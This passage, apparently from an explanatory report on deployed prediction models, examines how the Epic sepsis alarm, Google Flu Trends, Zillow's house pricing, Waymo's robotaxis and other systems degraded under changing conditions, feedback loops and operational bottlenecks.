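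None of these repairs involved retraining or a mechanistic model, so the team failures provide little support for the third and fourth claims. The failures do support a broader version of the second claim, that interaction can make a group perform worse than the same model working alone. The repairs also require someone with the authority to appoint a lead or set the rules, and there may be no such person when agents belonging to strangers meet in a public code repository or a booking system.

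## Records and case reports from deployed models

The experiments with cars, robots and teams of agents mostly took place in simulators, where researchers chose the shift and could repeat the run. Once a model is deployed, researchers no longer control the conditions, and its mistakes cause real losses. Deployment records can show how large these losses are and sometimes how common they are.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

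In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

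The model's area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well it ranks cases by risk, was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, catching 843 cases of sepsis and missing 1,709, or 67%. The same number of alerts assigned at random would have caught about 460. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not already received antibiotics in time, so for most of the others the alert probably came too late to matter.

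Epic had reported much better results, and distribution shift explains only part of the gap. Another part comes from how each group identified sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes alone, while the Michigan team also used clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which is a shortcut like those that image models learn. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order helps predict the label without giving anyone an early warning.

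*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sicker patients may be harder to classify, in which case any model would be less accurate at those hospitals.

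A second version, released in 2022, helps to distinguish a hard task from a bad model. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems while the first version ran silently. The table gives results for the second version, with the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

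| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the second version did better at all four, so difficult patients do not fully explain the first version's poor results. But Epic had changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the use of local data at the same time, and every site had adjusted the new version before using it. The study therefore cannot show how much the local data contributed.

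Accuracy still varies widely between sites, even after local adjustment. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Most alarms are also still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis.

### When an alert changes the record

All four health systems were using the second version's alerts to treat patients during the study, which complicates the measurement. A correct alert can make a model look worse than it is, as in the imaginary hospital whose alarms prompted treatment. It can also make a model look better, because it may prompt orders that are part of the 2026 study's definition of sepsis. Under that definition, a patient has sepsis only if organ function worsens and staff also take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics.

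Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert. Twenty have sepsis that staff would have treated anyway, and another 30 have failing organs for some other reason. If doctors order cultures and antibiotics for ten of these 30 patients because of the alert, the records will show 30 cases of sepsis. The share of alerts counted as correct will rise from 20% to 30%, although the model's scores have not changed.

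Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The bias is probably small here, because they found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, and staff had already been working with alerts from the old one. Running both models silently would have been the cleanest solution, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

Retraining on such records can do more damage than evaluating on them, because a model may learn that the patients it used to flag are now safe. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with records from about 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one round of retraining on data that a model's own use had altered, models lost between 9% and 39% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly do not flag. Two models used at the same time could also reduce each other's accuracy, because treatment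 prompted by one changes the outcomes that the other predicts. This supports the second claim, that feedback worsens the problem, although the size of the effect depends on how often the simulated doctors acted on the predictions.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing patients rather than predictions. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested the first Epic model this way in MetroHealth's emergency department. Staff saw the alerts for about half of nearly 600 patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following month. The trial took place at one hospital, where pharmacists also received the alerts. It shows that a model with poor accuracy elsewhere can still help when staff have a good plan for using it.

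### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used counts of web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures with a delay of about two weeks, and Google hoped to fill that gap. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examined why the system failed, and Lazer noted in a summary of the work that it had overshot by wide margins for three years.

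This had at least two causes. Google had chosen its search terms from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some terms tracked winter rather than flu. Engineers in another department of Google also kept changing the search engine. By 2012 it was suggesting related searches and returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led healthy people to search for flu. These changes were partly responsible for a concept shift, a change in the relation between searches and illness.

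A much simpler forecast, which used only old CDC figures and the time of year, had an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Even CDC data that were three weeks old predicted the current level of flu better than Google Flu Trends did. But when Lazer and colleagues combined the search data with the CDC data and kept recalibrating, the error fell to 0.23. The searches therefore contained useful information, and Google Flu Trends failed largely because Google did not recalibrate the model as new CDC figures arrived each week.

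This is a clear case of brittleness, since another method forecast flu well in the same winters. It does not support the demand for mechanistic models, because the better method was also fitted to past data and contained no theory of how flu spreads.

### How models age

The most frequently quoted figure about ageing comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who observed degradation in 91% of their tests. The models were not in use anywhere. The researchers took 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather in Basel, and imitated deployment:

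1. Pick a random date and train a model on the year before it.
2. Test the frozen model on data from a random later date.
3. Divide its squared error by the squared error at the time of training.

An error ratio of 1.5 means the squared error has grown by half. The study ran 20,000 simulations, applying four kinds of model to each dataset. Some models stayed accurate for several years. On one weather dataset, a neural network did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the accuracy of a penalised linear regression trained on the same data hardly changed.

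The 91% is the share of model and dataset combinations that got worse, with no stated minimum for how much worse, and these combinations are not a sample of the models that companies use. A frozen model's expected error cannot change if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stays fixed, so Vela and colleagues overstate their case when they call ageing a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain. Their results do show that some models are much more sensitive than others to changes too slight to notice in a chart of the data.

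Some of the apparent ageing was seasonal. Errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle even in data on flights and patients that had no visible yearly pattern. A weather model trained on three months of data had larger swings in error than one trained on a full year, much like the climate component trained only on January data.

Studies of clinical models show that simple ones also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, a formula published in 1999, uses a short list of factors to estimate a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Graeme Hickey and colleagues reported in 2013 that surgery in Britain had become so much safer that the formula predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. This is concept shift, and it happened even though doctors had chosen the factors for good medical reasons.

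Such a model may still rank patients correctly. If every patient's risk halves, their order stays the same and so does the AUC, but a predicted risk of 20% now means 10%. In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of records. The models continued to rank patients well but increasingly overestimated their risk. The random forests and neural networks kept accurate probabilities for longer than the regressions did. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would miss this error, which can often be corrected by rescaling the predictions.

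### Monitoring and retraining

Vela and colleagues write that regular retraining needs a signal that it is time to retrain, a reliable automatic procedure, and a constant supply of recent outcomes. The outcomes are often the hardest to get. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Retraining can also fail or erase earlier knowledge, which is one reason high-risk industries such as healthcare have preferred not to automate it.

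Monitoring can at least help staff decide when to stop using a model. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis alerts because the arrival of COVID-19 patients was causing too many spurious ones, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in 2021. Someone with the authority to turn off the alerts could prevent the harm without retraining the model.

Constant updating works well when outcomes arrive quickly. Facebook learns within minutes whether a user has clicked on an advertisement. Xinran He and colleagues reported in 2014 that the company's click predictions grew less accurate with every day since training, and that retraining daily instead of weekly reduced the error by about 1%. This loss is too small to call brittleness, and the company could easily avoid it.

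Google Maps faced a sharper change when lockdowns began in early 2020 and traffic worldwide fell by up to half. Google changed its models to prioritize traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks and give less weight to older ones. In September 2020 it said its predicted arrival times were accurate for more than 97% of trips, but it didn't say how it defined "accurate" or how the models had performed in the first weeks. A learned model seems to have stayed useful for road traffic, one of the critics' own examples, because each day's journeys supplied new labels.

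### Grocery shelves and power demand in 2020

A case report begins with a failure that somebody noticed. It can show how a fault spread, but it rarely proves what caused it. It also can't show how often similar systems succeed, because people don't write investigations of normal operation. The useful questions are what changed, whether links between parts spread the fault, what people decided, and whether another method would have done better.

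Instacart, a grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether an item would be on the shelf. The company told reporters that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% when shoppers began to stockpile in March 2020. Coupling probably made the drop worse, since customers who find empty shelves in one shop go to the next, and those who cannot find one product buy out its substitutes. Instacart's engineers then chose to train the model on as little as the last ten days of data instead of several weeks.

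It is easier to judge whether another method would have done better in electricity forecasting. France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, and demand for power dropped within days. David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude compared forecasting methods on that period. A model with fixed coefficients kept overestimating demand, while versions that adjusted their coefficients after each new observation recovered quickly. Adding data from Italy, where lockdown had begun earlier, improved the forecasts further. Before France's first lockdown, no method could have learned the effect of one from French data alone. The tests used recorded demand, but the comparison is fair because every method was tested on the same days.

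### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its offers depended on a forecast of the price each house would sell for three to six months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it had paid more for houses than it now expected to recover, and wrote down the value of its inventory by $304 million. It closed the home-buying business and planned to cut a quarter of its staff.

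House prices had risen unusually fast in the first half of the year, then slowed. Zillow said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions within a few months, by more than it had thought possible. The change in the market was not extreme, as a collapse in prices would have been.

A test on past sales also leaves out a feedback loop, in which the model's estimates affect which houses the company buys. Suppose the estimates are equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low, and that owners know what their houses are worth. Only owners who get a high offer accept. The average error over all houses is zero, but the company has overpaid by 5% for every house it owns. Zillow did not publish an estimate of how much of its loss arose this way.

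Human decisions made the loss larger. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Zillow managers who wanted to catch up with a rival had raised offers above the pricing system's original figures. The company also kept buying while a shortage of builders held up renovations, so it owned thousands of houses when the forecasts turned out to be wrong. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company could have adjusted its models and carried on, but decided the risk was too great for the likely return.

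Zillow's rival Opendoor bought about 15,000 houses in the same quarter with a similar approach and still made a gross profit, which makes it hard to blame machine learning itself. But a year later, after mortgage rates had jumped, Opendoor wrote down its housing inventory by $573 million, so its method was vulnerable too. Neither company's results show how a forecast based on economic theory would have performed.

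### A false report on Twitter

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Within about three minutes, shares in the S&P 500 lost roughly $136 billion in value. They recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story.

The market's reaction to the false Associated Press report is good evidence that linked markets pass on errors quickly, but it is weak evidence about machine learning, although commentators often cite it as a failure of trading algorithms that read the news. Some programs at the time traded on headlines, and price falls spread between markets because other programs follow prices. But nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the selling came from learned models, fixed rules and people, who also believed the report. Anyone who trusted the Associated Press would have drawn the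 same conclusion from the message. A rule requiring a second source would have avoided the mistake, but it would also delay trades whenever the news is true.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases, a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a backlog of these requests left some cars waiting.

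According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests for help rose far above the usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

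A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 18 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 26, the queue grows by six cars a minute, even though each car behaves exactly as it would on a quiet day. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait nine minutes.

The cars were therefore coupled both through the roads and through the people who answered their requests. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if each car and its remote helper deal only with that car. This case closely fits Leveson's warning about components and systems.

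The city's account is harsher. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. It also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so that number must count stops rather than separate cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

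Several human decisions contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small and kept them as it grew. It also continued to carry passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo later declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders cannot tell whether more staff would have been enough.

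Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that regional trains and the city's light rail also cut their service. But human drivers do not need permission from a call centre to cross a junction, so the comparison still counts against Waymo. Waymo's remedies are a signal that tells cars when an area has lost power, which reduces the number of requests, and an automatic warning to staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. The first remedy supplies missing context, in line with the third claim, but it does not change how the models learn from examples.

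### Waymo's crash record

On ordinary days, the same cars have a very good record. Waymo publishes crash rates for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, along with a benchmark for human drivers on similar streets. The table gives crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
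| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Their crash rate also varies much less between cities than the human rate does.

The human benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% that people are assumed not to report to the police. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, so most of the advantage remains.

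The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar advantage in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which it describes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers read the crash reports and kept only those serious enough that a person would normally have called the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. *Rise of the machines*, the study itself, adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

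Critics object to the comparison with the average driver, who may be distracted or in an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a reasonable objection about why Waymo's cars are safer, but passengers and pedestrians benefit whatever the reason. Koopman objects instead that such totals can hide unusual failures and traffic jams, as the blackout illustrates. A stopped car that delays an ambulance does not count as a crash, and a yearly rate per mile is the same whether hundreds of failures are spread over the year or happen in one evening.

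Waymo's fixes have not always stopped a problem from recurring. In May 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and that in November several stopped in flooded junctions in San Francisco and blocked traffic. Stopping is safer than driving into deep water, but the cars could not get through the junctions as many human drivers around them did.

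A similar sequence occurred at closed roadworks. At least 13 Waymo cars entered closed work zones on freeways in April and May 2026, according to ynet's *איבדו שליטה*, and Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software. On 5 November, three more cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101, where people were working. Nobody was hurt. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew them from freeways in its other markets. Competent drivers recognise a closed road, so these failures show brittleness that persisted after an attempted repair. They do not contradict Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets, but the low crash rate in that comparison is not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways.
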